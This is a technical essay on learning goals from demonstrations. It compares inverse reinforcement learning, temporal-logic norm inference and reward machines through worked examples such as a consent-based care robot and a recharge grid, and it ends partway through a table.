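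Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the assumption that fails in such cases. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and they prove that a Markovian reward can represent these preferences exactly when five axioms hold. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. The fifth concerns time. Together they imply that the utility u of a history h preceded by one more step t is

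u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the discount γ(t) may depend on the step. For two possible continuations A and B, it follows that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Since γ(t) is never negative, what happened at step t can shrink the difference between A and B but cannot reverse it. The alternating norms require a reversal because going east is better after visiting the west, and going west is better after visiting the east.

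Bowling and colleagues show that Abel's two-state example also violates the fifth axiom, and they point out that a suitable extension of the state removes the difficulty. Rewards are therefore adequate if the state records enough of the past. If the reward may depend on the entire history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary, because the reward for each step can be set to the change in u, though computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

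Using several reward numbers instead of one does not add the missing memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a combination of Markovian rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. But each of these policies assigns a fixed action to each state, so none can alternate between actions in the same state.

### The consent experiment

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, moved the argument to a more realistic setting and ran an IRL algorithm on it. A care robot looks after someone who is ill, and it should give care only if the person wants it. At each step, the person consents to care with probability 0.1, withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot must act on the most recent signal. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the norm is

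G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

This means that once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until the person withdraws consent, and then gives none until the person consents again.

In each of 500 trials, a planner that had this formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. The IRL algorithm inferred a reward from them, and the researchers ran the resulting policy for 30 episodes of the same length. In every trial, on 30% to 70% of steps, the robot either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted.

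Kasenberg and colleagues gave the demonstrator the correct norm and did not try to infer it from the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that one method fails on the task but not that norm inference succeeds. They say that their method could find the norm in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complex. Its size, counted as before, is 15, compared with 10 for the drying rule.

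There is also a problem with the explanation for the failure. Kasenberg and colleagues say that the robot needs the last signal and that the state does not contain it. However, the state does contain careGiven, which records whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A robot that has followed the norm so far can use its own last action as a reminder:

| Signal now | Care at the last step | Correct action |
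|---|---|---|
| Consent given | Yes or no | Give care |
| Consent withdrawn | Yes or no | Do not give care |
| None | Yes | Give care |
| None | No | Do not give care |

These four rows cover all six states and describe a policy with one fixed action per state. After the first signal, the policy follows the norm perfectly. A Markovian reward can make this policy optimal, for instance a reward that equals 1 whenever the robot takes the action in the table. IRL could therefore learn the norm in this environment, at least if the reward can depend on both the state and the action.

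The algorithm failed because of the features it had. Kasenberg and colleagues used one feature for each of the six states and none for actions, so the reward was a function R(s) of the state alone. The next state consists of the robot's latest action a and a fresh random signal σ′, which gives

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · (the average of V(a, σ′) over the possible signals)

The current state s affects only the first term, which is the same for both actions, so whichever action is better in one state is better in every state. An optimal robot either always gives care or never does, even when the person signals the opposite. Over a long run, either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range.

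If the state lacked careGiven, the experiment would be a fair test of memory. The best policy with a fixed action per state could respond to a signal when it came but would have to guess on the other 80% of steps, so it would be wrong about 40% of the time. A robot that relies on careGiven also takes any mistake it makes as its cue and repeats it until the next signal, which comes after five steps on average. In the proof with three states, the state cannot substitute for memory, because the middle state contains no information about where the agent came from.

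### "Add it to the state"

Kasenberg and colleagues expected defenders of IRL to reply that a designer can simply add the person's current preference to the state. They agree that this would work here. Their answer is that someone who relies on it must be assuming one of three things, and they find fault with each:

1. Designers can foresee every relevant fact about the past. Kasenberg and colleagues consider this nearly the same as already knowing the norm, which would leave IRL with nothing to do.
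2. The state can hold the whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, and it could not generalise from one situation to another.
3. The learner can work out for itself what to remember. This, they say, is what norm inference does, since the automaton for a formula stores exactly the history that the formula needs.

The claim about foresight is too strong. A designer can know that a fact matters without knowing what the robot should do about it. If the designer adds a "wet" flag, IRL still has to learn from the demonstrations whether the robot should recharge when wet or only when dry. A designer can also add several flags that might be relevant and let the learner give the useless ones a weight of zero. However, each flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags multiply it by 1,024. Formula learners also depend on a designer's choices, and Kasenberg and colleagues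 accept that somebody has to supply the propositions.

Designers can also get some warning that the state is missing a fact. The method in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a base reward and then learns adjustments to it for different trajectories. In one simulated task, the demonstrator made two left-or-right decisions that depended on a context the state did not include. The method learned a distinct pattern of adjustments for each of the four combinations of decisions. Such patterns suggest that something is missing, but someone still has to work out what.

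The objection to whole histories is well founded, because storing even a short history greatly increases the number of possible states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives the example of a labyrinth with 127 locations, where a state that holds the last two locations has 127², or 16,129, possible values. Holding three would give more than two million. A window of fixed length can also miss the relevant event. If the care robot stored only the person's signals from the last two steps, and not its own actions, it would have no record of a signal given ten steps ago.

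The critics concede most on the third assumption. Kasenberg and colleagues grant that other methods could learn a memory and a reward together, and they mention recurrent neural networks, which update an internal state at each step. But they caution that people may not be able to interpret such a memory, which could make it unsuitable for ethical uses. Arnold and colleagues had conceded less a year earlier. They described "moral splitting", in which a process distinguishes otherwise identical states by their morally relevant history, but they insisted that any such process would be external to IRL. Whether to call the combined system IRL is a matter of definition, and matters less in practice than whether the system can learn tasks that depend on history.

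### IRL with an inferred automaton

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. Its method infers an automaton that tracks progress through a task, forms the product of the environment and the automaton, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on the result. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's surroundings, its action and the state of the automaton.

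They tested the program on a simulated aircraft that flies over a map. In the hardest of three tasks, the aircraft had to visit regions dominated by buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, in that order. They compared the program with two other versions of IRL. One had no memory, and the other had four flags that recorded which types of region the aircraft had already visited.

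On ten new maps, IRL without memory completed each task at most 2% of the time. Adding the four flags raised the success rate to 93% and 89% on the two easier tasks, but only to 11% on the hardest. The version with the automaton succeeded 96% of the time on the hardest task and 95% on the easiest, where it was barely better than the flags.

The results for the easier tasks are evidence against the claim that designers need to know the norm in advance. Flags for places visited are a generic kind of memory, and they worked almost as well as an automaton built for the task. Memarian and colleagues attribute the failure on the hardest task to the second visit to the buildings, which a flag cannot record, but this is only part of the explanation. The flags do change after each of the first four regions, so a policy could return to the buildings once all four flags are raised. The flags don't show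 whether the aircraft has made that final visit, or has failed the task by going back to the buildings too early. The 11% may therefore reflect trouble in learning a good reward as well as a gap in the memory.

Learning the automaton also required more information than demonstrations provide. Memarian and colleagues gave the program the list of region types. The program then proposed sequences of regions, and the demonstrator tried each one while the environment reported whether the sequence completed the task. The program found the correct automaton for every task within three rounds. For the hardest task, an intermediate automaton accepted the correct sequence but also accepted one in which the aircraft went from the buildings to the barrels, then started again and finished the route. Successful demonstrations alone would not have ruled out the second sequence, so the program also needed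 the failed attempts.

Other researchers have inferred the memory from behaviour without such queries, in the form of reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers them from expert behaviour, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns the labelling function as well. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for tasks of limited length, an automaton can supply enough memory for any history-dependent reward with finitely many values. The proof gives the automaton separate states for the steps of every possible trajectory, so it doesn't guarantee that the automaton is small enough to learn.

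### IRL with recurrent memory

The recurrent networks that Kasenberg and colleagues mentioned as a possibility are now in use. Sheng and colleagues assume that a demonstrator switches among a few goals, each with its own Markovian reward. Their program, PRISM, uses a small recurrent network that processes the trajectory step by step and estimates which goal is active, without anyone having to specify how far back the relevant history goes. PRISM alternates between improving these estimates and refitting each reward to the steps assigned to it.

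One test of PRISM has a known answer. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid heads for a goal but sometimes meets a barrier. A hidden counter tracks how many times this has happened since the agent last switched between pursuing the goal and giving up. Each encounter raises the probability of switching by 0.15, up to 0.9. The current tile does not reveal the count. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour better than standard maximum-entropy IRL, and its estimates of the active goal followed the hidden counter. Another method, which treats switching as memoryless, predicted behaviour almost as well as PRISM but recovered the goal of giving up less accurately.

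Sheng and colleagues also used recordings of ten thirsty mice in the 127-location labyrinth. A mouse could drink at most once every 90 seconds, so the value of going to the water depended on when it had last drunk. PRISM identified three goals, which the researchers named seeking water, going home and exploring. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for a method that stored the last two locations in the state. On recordings of people operating robot arms, PRISM separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling without labels.

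The consent task similarly has two modes of behaviour, and the history determines which one applies. PRISM looks well suited to it, but Sheng and colleagues measured how well the program predicts behaviour and recovers rewards, not whether a robot acting on those rewards would follow a norm.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly how much a program must remember to copy an expert's actions without inferring a goal. Two histories can share a memory state if the expert acts the same way now and would keep acting the same way after any later observations that could follow both. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, then waits. It needs two bits of memory while it waits, one after the grasp and none after it has placed the object.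 The alternating norms need one bit. By this measure, the consent task needs none after the first signal, because the robot's last action already shows what the person wants. A robot can likewise store information in the position of its body, so Li and colleagues checked for this effect in their own experiments.

Their results also suggest that a learner can work out from demonstrations alone what it doesn't need to remember. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never affected the expert's choices. The network learned to keep almost no information about it.

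Long delays were much harder. On a standard memory test, none of the 32 runs that had to remember two or three bits for 100 steps met the researchers' criteria, which included a success rate of at least 99%. Extra training on the expert's future behaviour helped on a different task, in which the robot worked from images. At the longest delay, it raised the number of runs that retained the necessary information from zero to six out of eight, and the success rate from 8% to 57%.

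An automaton does not have this weakness. Once a learner has the right formula for the water rule, the automaton stays in the state "wet" until the robot dries off, even if that takes a thousand steps. But the learner has to find the formula first, and Kasenberg and colleagues expected that to take a long time for the consent norm.

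## Preferences that come in degrees, and reward machines as a middle form

An automaton can track a long history, but a formula only sorts traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Many goals need finer distinctions. A courier wants to arrive soon, a driver will take a slightly longer route to avoid a toll, and most owners would rather their robot recharge while wet than drive into lava. Reward functions suit such goals because the difference between two rewards can match the strength of the preference.

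### Speed and the risk of losing

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no specifications cannot encode every goal, such as "run as fast as possible", but they argue that one can often recast such a goal as a yes-or-no task. For example, if an agent has some chance of entering a losing state at every time step, it will run as fast as it can even if its only goal is "win the race".

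Suppose the chance of losing at each step is ε. A runner who needs T steps wins with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ, which falls as T grows. With ε = 0.01, a runner who takes 100 steps wins 36.6% of the time, and one who takes 90 steps wins 40.5%. The probability of winning equals the value of a reward of 1 at the finish, discounted by γ = 1 − ε per step.

The reply holds only if the environment contains such a risk. If nothing can go wrong on the way, a runner who walks to the finish is as certain to satisfy the formula as one who sprints, so the formula gives no reason to hurry. A deadline, such as "finish within 90 steps", helps only a little, because it only distinguishes finishing on time from finishing late.

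Even when there is a risk, its size determines how much speed is worth. Suppose an agent can walk the course in 20 steps or run it in 10, and running adds a 5% chance of a fall that loses the race. With ε = 0.01, the agent wins 85.9% of the time by running and 81.8% by walking, so it runs. With ε = 0.001, the figures are 94.1% and 98.0%, so it walks. An agent that wanted to go as fast as possible would run in both cases.

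Maximising the chance of winning also differs from minimising the average time. With ε = 0.1, the chance of winning is 35% on a route that always takes 10 steps, and 52% on a route that takes either 1 step or 19, with equal probability. Both routes average 10 steps, so they would have equal value under an undiscounted penalty of 1 per step.

Inference adds a further difficulty beyond planning. The KL score described earlier uses only the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, so a fast run and a slow run that both satisfy it count as the same evidence. The causal-entropy model plans ahead, so it can favor the faster plan, but only to the extent that speed raises the chance of success. With ε = 0.001, a 10-step run succeeds about one percentage point more often than a 20-step run. If the weight λ on success is 5, the model makes the faster plan only about 1.05 times as likely as the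 slower one. A demonstrator who chose the fast plan 20 times as often would need a λ of around 300. However, the program sets λ to match the demonstrator's success rate, so it cannot also adjust λ to match the demonstrator's preference for speed.

### Trade-offs between rules

A formula that joins several clauses with "and" is false if any clause is false. For example, the recharge formula is false if the robot recharges while wet, and equally false if the robot crosses lava ten times. The formula therefore gives a planner that must commit one of these faults no basis for choosing the lesser one.

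Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) can express some rankings of three behaviours. Their example has one state and three actions, A, B and C, each of which leads back to that state. The desired ranking puts "always A" above "always B" and "always B" above "always C". To rank "always A" above "always B", a formula must be true of "always A" and false of "always B". But to rank "always B" above "always C", it must be true of "always B". No formula can do both, while rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions produce the ranking.

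The proof assumes that the environment and policies are deterministic. When outcomes are random, a policy can satisfy a formula with any probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities can rank many policies. The race argument therefore depends on a risk of losing.

The violation cost that Kasenberg and Scheutz use introduces degrees in another way, by counting the time steps one would have to delete to remove the violation. As Kasenberg and colleagues explain, this assumes that a long violation is worse than a short one. It does not measure how serious a violation is, so one step on a lava tile counts the same as one step on a tile that someone has merely asked the robot to avoid. They leave to future work how to determine which norms are most critical and how to manage conflicts between them. An engineer could weight each rule and add up the weighted violations, but the result would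 be a reward function with memory.

A single Markovian reward does not capture every trade-off either. Skalse and Abate found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such rewards cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk. For example, a traveller who dislikes uncertainty might prefer a trip that always takes 10 steps to one that is equally likely to take 1 or 19, even though the average is the same. A fixed penalty per step cannot represent that preference.

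### Robustness as a graded score

Signal temporal logic (STL) offers degrees without leaving logic. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the robot is more than 1 metre from lava". The robustness of such a statement at a given moment is the margin by which it holds. At 1.2 metres from lava, the robustness is 0.2, and at 0.9 metres it is −0.1. The standard definition builds up the score of a longer formula as follows:

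- "Not" changes the sign of the score.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

A trace with a positive robustness score satisfies the formula, and a trace with a negative score violates it. The size of the score is a safety margin. A trace with a score of 0.2 would still satisfy the formula if every margin shrank by less than 0.2.

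Suppose the rule is to stay more than 1 metre from lava at all times and eventually come within 0.5 metres of a charger:

| Trace | Smallest distance to lava | Smallest distance to charger | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | min(0.2, 0.4) = 0.2 |
| Same route, ten times slower | 1.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 |
| Wide detour, poor parking | 3.0 m | 0.4 m | min(2.0, 0.1) = 0.1 |
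| Too close to lava for one second | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | min(−0.1, 0.4) = −0.1 |
| Too close to lava for a minute | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | −0.1 |

Unlike a truth value, the score distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one. But it ignores speed and how long a violation lasts, because "always" keeps only the worst moment. It also implicitly weights the quantities it compares. The direct route beats the wide detour in the table because a metre of distance from lava counts as much as a metre of parking accuracy. If an engineer recorded the distance to the charger in centimetres, the direct route would still score 0.2, but the detour would score 2.0 and win. Scaling each quantity by its importance would fix this, but someone would have to choose the scales, as with the weights of a reward.

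Subramani and colleagues leave STL out of their comparison because they consider it equivalent to LTL when time and states are discrete. This is true of whether a trace passes or fails, but two passing traces can still have different robustness scores, so the paper's results do not cover planners that maximise robustness.

### Norm inference from a reward-driven demonstrator

If formulas represent degrees badly, a program that infers formulas should perform poorly when the demonstrator is maximising a reward. Kasenberg and colleagues tested this in the same paper as their consent experiment. An agent moved north, south, east or west on a 4-by-4 grid. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. If it hit a wall, it stayed in place. In each of 50 trials, they drew a reward for every cell from a normal distribution with mean 0 and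 variance 1, computed the best policy and recorded 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's method then searched for formulas that fit the demonstrations. A planner followed each formula for another 30 episodes, and the researchers compared its average reward with the demonstrator's. The two averages were close in many cases. Kasenberg and colleagues present the results as a scatter plot without a summary statistic. When the search returned several formulas for one trial, the plot includes a point for each, so it does not show how well a user who had to choose one would have done.

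This was an easy test because the learner's vocabulary had one proposition for each of the 16 cells, so a formula could name the demonstrator's favourite. Among 16 random draws of this kind, the highest averages about 1.77 and the next highest about 1.28. Twelve of the cells are on the edge of the grid, where an agent can stay put by pushing against the wall, so a demonstrator will often go to one good cell and stay there except when it slips. "Always be in that cell" describes this behaviour well, but it leaves out the value of the other 15 cells.

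The violation cost makes the formula even more like a reward. Making a trace satisfy G c, where c is the proposition for one cell, requires deleting every step the agent spends elsewhere. The violation cost is then the discounted number of those steps, and minimising it is the same as maximising a reward of 1 in that cell and 0 in all others. Likewise, G(c₁ ∨ c₂) corresponds to a reward of 1 in either of two cells. With this vocabulary, the learner could express every reward function with only the values 0 and 1, and it was using such a function to approximate a finer-grained function of the agent's position.

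A harder test would use a few colours, each shared by many cells, or block the best cell and check whether the learner could predict the demonstrator's second choice.

Kasenberg and colleagues use the result to support a "normative wager". They argue that norm inference can handle both norm-governed and reward-driven demonstrators, whereas IRL fails on norms that involve memory. They did not run IRL on the grid because they accept that it works for reward-driven demonstrators. The evidence for the wager is therefore this lenient test and the consent experiment, where the choice of features was enough to make IRL fail.

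### The recharge task as a reward machine

A reward machine combines the memory of an automaton with the numbers of a reward function. It has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the start. When it reads a label ℓ at node u, a transition function δᵤ(u, ℓ) gives the next node, and an output function δᵣ(u, ℓ) gives the reward. For the recharge task, three nodes are enough:

| Node | Blue tile | Brown tile | Yellow tile | Red tile | Plain tile |
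|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Wet, −1 | Dry, −1 | End, +50 | End, −100 | Dry, −1 |
| Wet | Wet, −1 | Dry, −1 | End, −20 | End, −100 | Wet, −1 |
| End | End, 0 | End, 0 | End, 0 | End, 0 | End, 0 |

The earlier automaton for this task had four states because it needed separate states for success and failure. Here a single "End" state is enough, because the reward on the transition into it distinguishes the two outcomes. As before, the reward is Markovian on the product MDP, so ordinary planning and IRL methods apply.

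The numbers in the table express preferences that the formula could not. Each step reduces the total reward by 1, so the robot has a reason to hurry. Recharging while dry gives 70 more reward than recharging while wet, so without discounting the robot will take a detour of up to 70 steps to dry off. It will also prefer a wet recharge to lava. If the machine instead gave a reward of 1 for reaching yellow while dry and 0 for everything else, it would express the original yes-or-no goal, apart from any effect of discounting.

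Even when a reward has memory, its values still have to be right, because they can also have unintended consequences. For example, a dry robot that needs more than 150 ordinary steps to reach a charger gets a higher total reward by stepping straight into lava. The journey loses more than 150 points and recharging returns only 50, while the penalty for lava is 100.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a mining example in which both memory and degrees of preference matter. An agent has to collect ore and take it to a marketplace while avoiding traps. The reward for delivery is 1 if the agent collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. A formula that accepts either metal does not express the preference for platinum, while one that requires platinum counts gold as a failure. Under the reward machine, platinum is worth up to nine extra steps with a discount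 factor of γ = 0.99, but not even one with γ = 0.9. The paper also introduces machines with random rewards, because an ordinary reward machine gives a fixed reward for each transition and so cannot represent noisy rewards.

Many methods for learning reward machines require the learner to see the rewards. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use traces that record the reward at every step, and their method is up to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods. In one of their environments, an agent must fetch a key, use it to reach a toilet in a locked room, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere to earn a reward. The agent can see only which area it is in. The smallest machine that predicts the reward has two nodes, one for before the agent reaches the toilet and one for after, and it does not record whether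 the agent has the key. Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second machine for facts about the past that affect what the agent can do next.

Demonstrations do not usually include rewards, so a learner has only behaviour to learn from. If the learner's observations did not include the key, the learner would detect that the demonstrator acts differently with and without it, and could wrongly infer that having the key is part of the goal.

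### Recovering a machine from behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer a reward machine without observing its rewards or its current node. The method takes as input the environment, the label of each state, an upper limit on the number of nodes, and a prefix tree policy, which describes how the demonstrator acts after every possible sequence of labels up to some length.

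If π is the demonstrator's policy on the product of the environment and the machine, the prefix tree policy is

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(σ))

where σ is the sequence of labels so far and δᵤ*(σ) is the node that the machine reaches after reading it. The demonstrator chooses actions according to the state and the node. The learner cannot see the node, but it can see the labels that led there.

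Suppose the demonstrator stands on the same plain tile in two episodes. In the first, it has crossed water and tends to head for a brown tile. In the second, it has crossed water and then a brown tile, and tends to head for the charger. The state is the same but the behavior differs, so the two histories must have led to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. Matching behavior does not show that two histories led to the same node, because a demonstrator can behave identically at different nodes.

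The program turns these observations into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical constraints. A variable b(i, k, j) is true if label k takes the machine from node i to node j. The constraints are:

- From each node, each label leads to exactly one node.
- The two histories in a negative example never end at the same node.
- If a label brings the machine to a node, repeating that label leaves it there. This constraint is optional and suits tasks in which the time spent on a tile does not matter.

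The program searches for the machine's memory by solving a logic problem with one node, then two, and so on until a solution exists. In the recharge example, one node is not enough once there is a negative example. After finding the transitions, the program forms the product MDP and uses an ordinary IRL method to find rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × m² are enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and m is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. If two candidate machines run side by side in the environment, the environment's state and the two machines' current nodes can combine in at most |S| × m² ways. A longer history must repeat one of these combinations. Cutting out the loop between the repetitions leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any disagreement between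 the machines must therefore appear in a history within the bound.

In their patrol task, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid visits four rooms in a fixed order. The machine has four nodes, so the bound on history length is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, but six labels were enough. The solver found six solutions, which were the six ways of renaming the three nodes other than the start. The optional constraint reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solving time from 7 seconds to 0.8. With a hallway between the rooms, the program needed histories of nine labels, because the agent had to pass through the hallway to reach each room.

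The method recovers a machine only up to policy equivalence. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. In one experiment with stacked blocks, the demonstrator, a robot, had to build arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. Success gave a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the demonstrator's actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random. The true machine had four nodes, including separate ones for success and failure, but the demonstrator behaved the same way at both. A search for four-node machines found more than 1,000 sets of transitions that fitted the behaviour. A search for three-node machines found only one, not counting versions with the nodes renamed, and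 it merged the success and failure nodes.

Merging them does no harm if the rewards on the transitions into them still favour b over d, as in the recharge table. But equivalence can also hide a missing rule. Suppose brown tiles surround every pool on the demonstrator's grid, so that a robot cannot leave the water without drying off. A machine without a "wet" node then predicts the same behaviour as the true machine. More demonstrations on that grid cannot show which machine is correct, although the two would predict different behaviour on a grid with a charger next to the water.

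The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities. With finitely many demonstrations, two estimated probabilities will nearly always differ slightly, even if the true ones are equal. A program that treated every difference as a negative example would add unnecessary nodes, so a practical version needs a way to decide which differences are real.

### Bayesian inference of reward machines

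Topper and colleagues start from recorded episodes of a noisy demonstrator. They model the probability of an action as proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's long-term value at the current state and node, and α measures how consistently the demonstrator picks the best action. For any proposed reward machine, the program computes which node each recorded history leads to and how probable the demonstrator's actions would be there. A prior distribution gives higher probability to machines in which most labels give no reward and leave the node unchanged.

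The program searches for the most probable machine by simulated annealing. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards, accepting changes for the worse less often as the search goes on. Early versions changed one entry at a time and got stuck, so the program makes large changes at first and smaller ones later. The user must supply the number of nodes and the set of possible reward values.

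Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grids. One was a version of the recharge task. In another, an agent had to bring coffee to an office without hitting decorations. The third had two coffee machines and gave a reward of 1 for delivering weak coffee and 2 for strong coffee. For each grid, they ran the search three times, kept the most probable machine, trained an agent on it and measured the agent's true reward over 100 episodes.

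| | Recharge | Coffee | Weak or strong coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the true machine | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 of 25 steps | 100 of 100 steps | 300 of 100 steps |
| Machines sampled per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Demonstrator's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner beat the demonstrator on both coffee tasks because it followed the inferred reward without the demonstrator's noise. Its average of 2.0 on the third grid means it brought strong coffee every time. It had therefore learned that strong coffee was the better outcome, even though the demonstrator often did worse.

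However, an agent with the yes-or-no goal "deliver strong coffee" would also have scored 2.0. Graded rewards would matter if the strong-coffee machine were broken or far away, and the agent had to decide whether weak coffee was better than none or worth the time saved. The experiment did not include such a case, so although it shows that the method can find a useful reward machine in a space that includes graded rewards, it does not show that graded rewards improved the agent's behaviour.

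The paper's comparison with binary rewards is weaker still, because Topper and colleagues never ran the method they compare against. Their abstract says that their method compares favourably with an existing one that learns only binary non-Markovian rewards, meaning the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. They judged that method too slow to run because it has to determine which specifications imply which others before the search starts. The original pool of 930 formulas has about 430,000 pairs to check. The millions of machines in Topper and colleagues' search space would produce trillions of pairs, which would take weeks or months.

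This is a fair objection to the 2017 algorithm, but it does not apply to yes-or-no goals in general, because the later program DISS does not need a pool prepared in advance.

### What remains once rewards have memory

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines and LTL. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. By this standard, reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markovian rewards, but reward machines and LTL can each produce rankings that the other cannot. The example with three actions shows a ranking that LTL cannot produce.

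Reward machines cannot express an absolute prohibition over unlimited time. For example, an agent might start in a safe place and have probability α at each step of entering lava, which it can never leave. Under the formula G ¬red, which forbids ever entering the lava, a policy with α = 0 succeeds with certainty. Any policy with α above 0 eventually enters the lava, so it succeeds with probability 0. The formula therefore ranks the perfectly safe policy above all others, which it ranks equally.

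No reward machine can produce this ranking, because with discounting a tiny change in a policy makes only a tiny change in its value. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it stays safe, with γ = 0.9. A perfectly safe policy has a value of 10, one with α = 0.001 has a value of 9.90, and one with α = 0.01 has a value of 9.08. These small differences will look too lenient to someone who regards the prohibition as absolute. But under the formula, an agent that enters lava once in a thousand steps on average ranks no higher than one that heads there immediately, and few people would want that either.

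The difference disappears when episodes have a fixed length. Over 100 steps, the policy with α = 0.001 obeys the rule 90.5% of the time, and its success rate changes smoothly with α. A reward machine can then match any formula exactly if it counts the steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end of each trace that satisfies the formula. Most of the demonstrations described so far have a limited length, so for those tasks a yes-or-no specification is a special case of a reward machine, although the machine may need many more nodes.

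Neither LTL nor a reward machine can capture every preference. For example, someone might want a robot to succeed at least half the time and not care about any improvement beyond that. Subramani and colleagues prove that no objective can express this if it gives each trace a number and ranks policies by the average, as both LTL and reward machines do. Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, although many tasks with temporal rules call for policies with memory. Their proofs that a formalism cannot express some ranking still hold when policies with memory are allowed. They did not study how hard each kind of objective is to optimise.

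Once rewards can depend on past events, the choice between formulas and reward machines is mainly about what to assume before seeing any data. Learning a formula involves assuming that the demonstrator cares only whether a trace satisfies it. If this is true, the learner has no reward values to estimate and may need few demonstrations, as in the search for the drying rule. If the demonstrator was weighing speed against safety, the learner will still return a formula, but the formula won't show how much speed the demonstrator would give up for safety. A reward-machine learner can represent this trade-off but has to estimate it from behaviour, which may be consistent with many values.

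Formulas also remain easier to combine than reward machines, since a trace satisfies the conjunction of two formulas only if it satisfies both. If an engineer adds the outputs of two reward machines, a large enough reward from one can outweigh a penalty from the other. An engineer who learned "avoid lava" and "recharge" as separate machines would have to put their rewards on a common scale before a robot could safely pursue both.

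## Who chooses the vocabulary, and what happens when a word is missing

Formulas and reward machines both work on labels rather than raw states, and in most of the examples so far someone had already chosen the right labels. For the search that found the drying rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave the robot four propositions: red, blue, brown and yellow. The robot's existing rules, about lava and recharging, use only red and yellow. A designer who did not know about drying off could easily have left out brown.

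If the vocabulary lacks brown, no formula can express the drying rule. The truth of a formula depends only on the labels, and a brown tile would have the same label as an uncoloured one, the empty set. A trace that runs blue, brown, yellow would therefore have the same labels as one that runs blue, uncoloured, yellow. Only the first obeys the drying rule, but every formula is either true of both or false of both. A reward function whose features omit brown has the same limit, even with memory, because the two histories look the same at every step.

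The labelling function can also be wrong about a proposition that is in the vocabulary. Suppose the colour sensor mistakes shadows for brown tiles. A robot with the correct drying rule may then leave the water, cross a shadow and recharge while wet. A program that checks the trace against the formula will find no violation, because it relies on the same labels.

### The recharge grid without "brown"

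An example shows what a learner does when the right rule is unavailable. The example uses made-up chance rates and assumes that the candidate rules include the wrong rule "never recharge after touching water", or H(yellow → ¬P blue).

As in the original experiment, the program combines each candidate with the known requirement (reach yellow, avoid red) and scores the combination. Random actions satisfy the known requirement with probability 0.05, and both the known requirement and the wrong rule with probability 0.01. The operator gives five demonstrations, all following the drying rule. In some, the robot stays out of the water. In the others, it gets wet, crosses a brown tile and then recharges, which breaks the wrong rule.

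The score for each demonstration is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's success rate and the chance rate:

| | Wrong rule holds in 3 of 5 | Wrong rule holds in 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | −ln 0.05 = 3.00 | −ln 0.05 = 3.00 |
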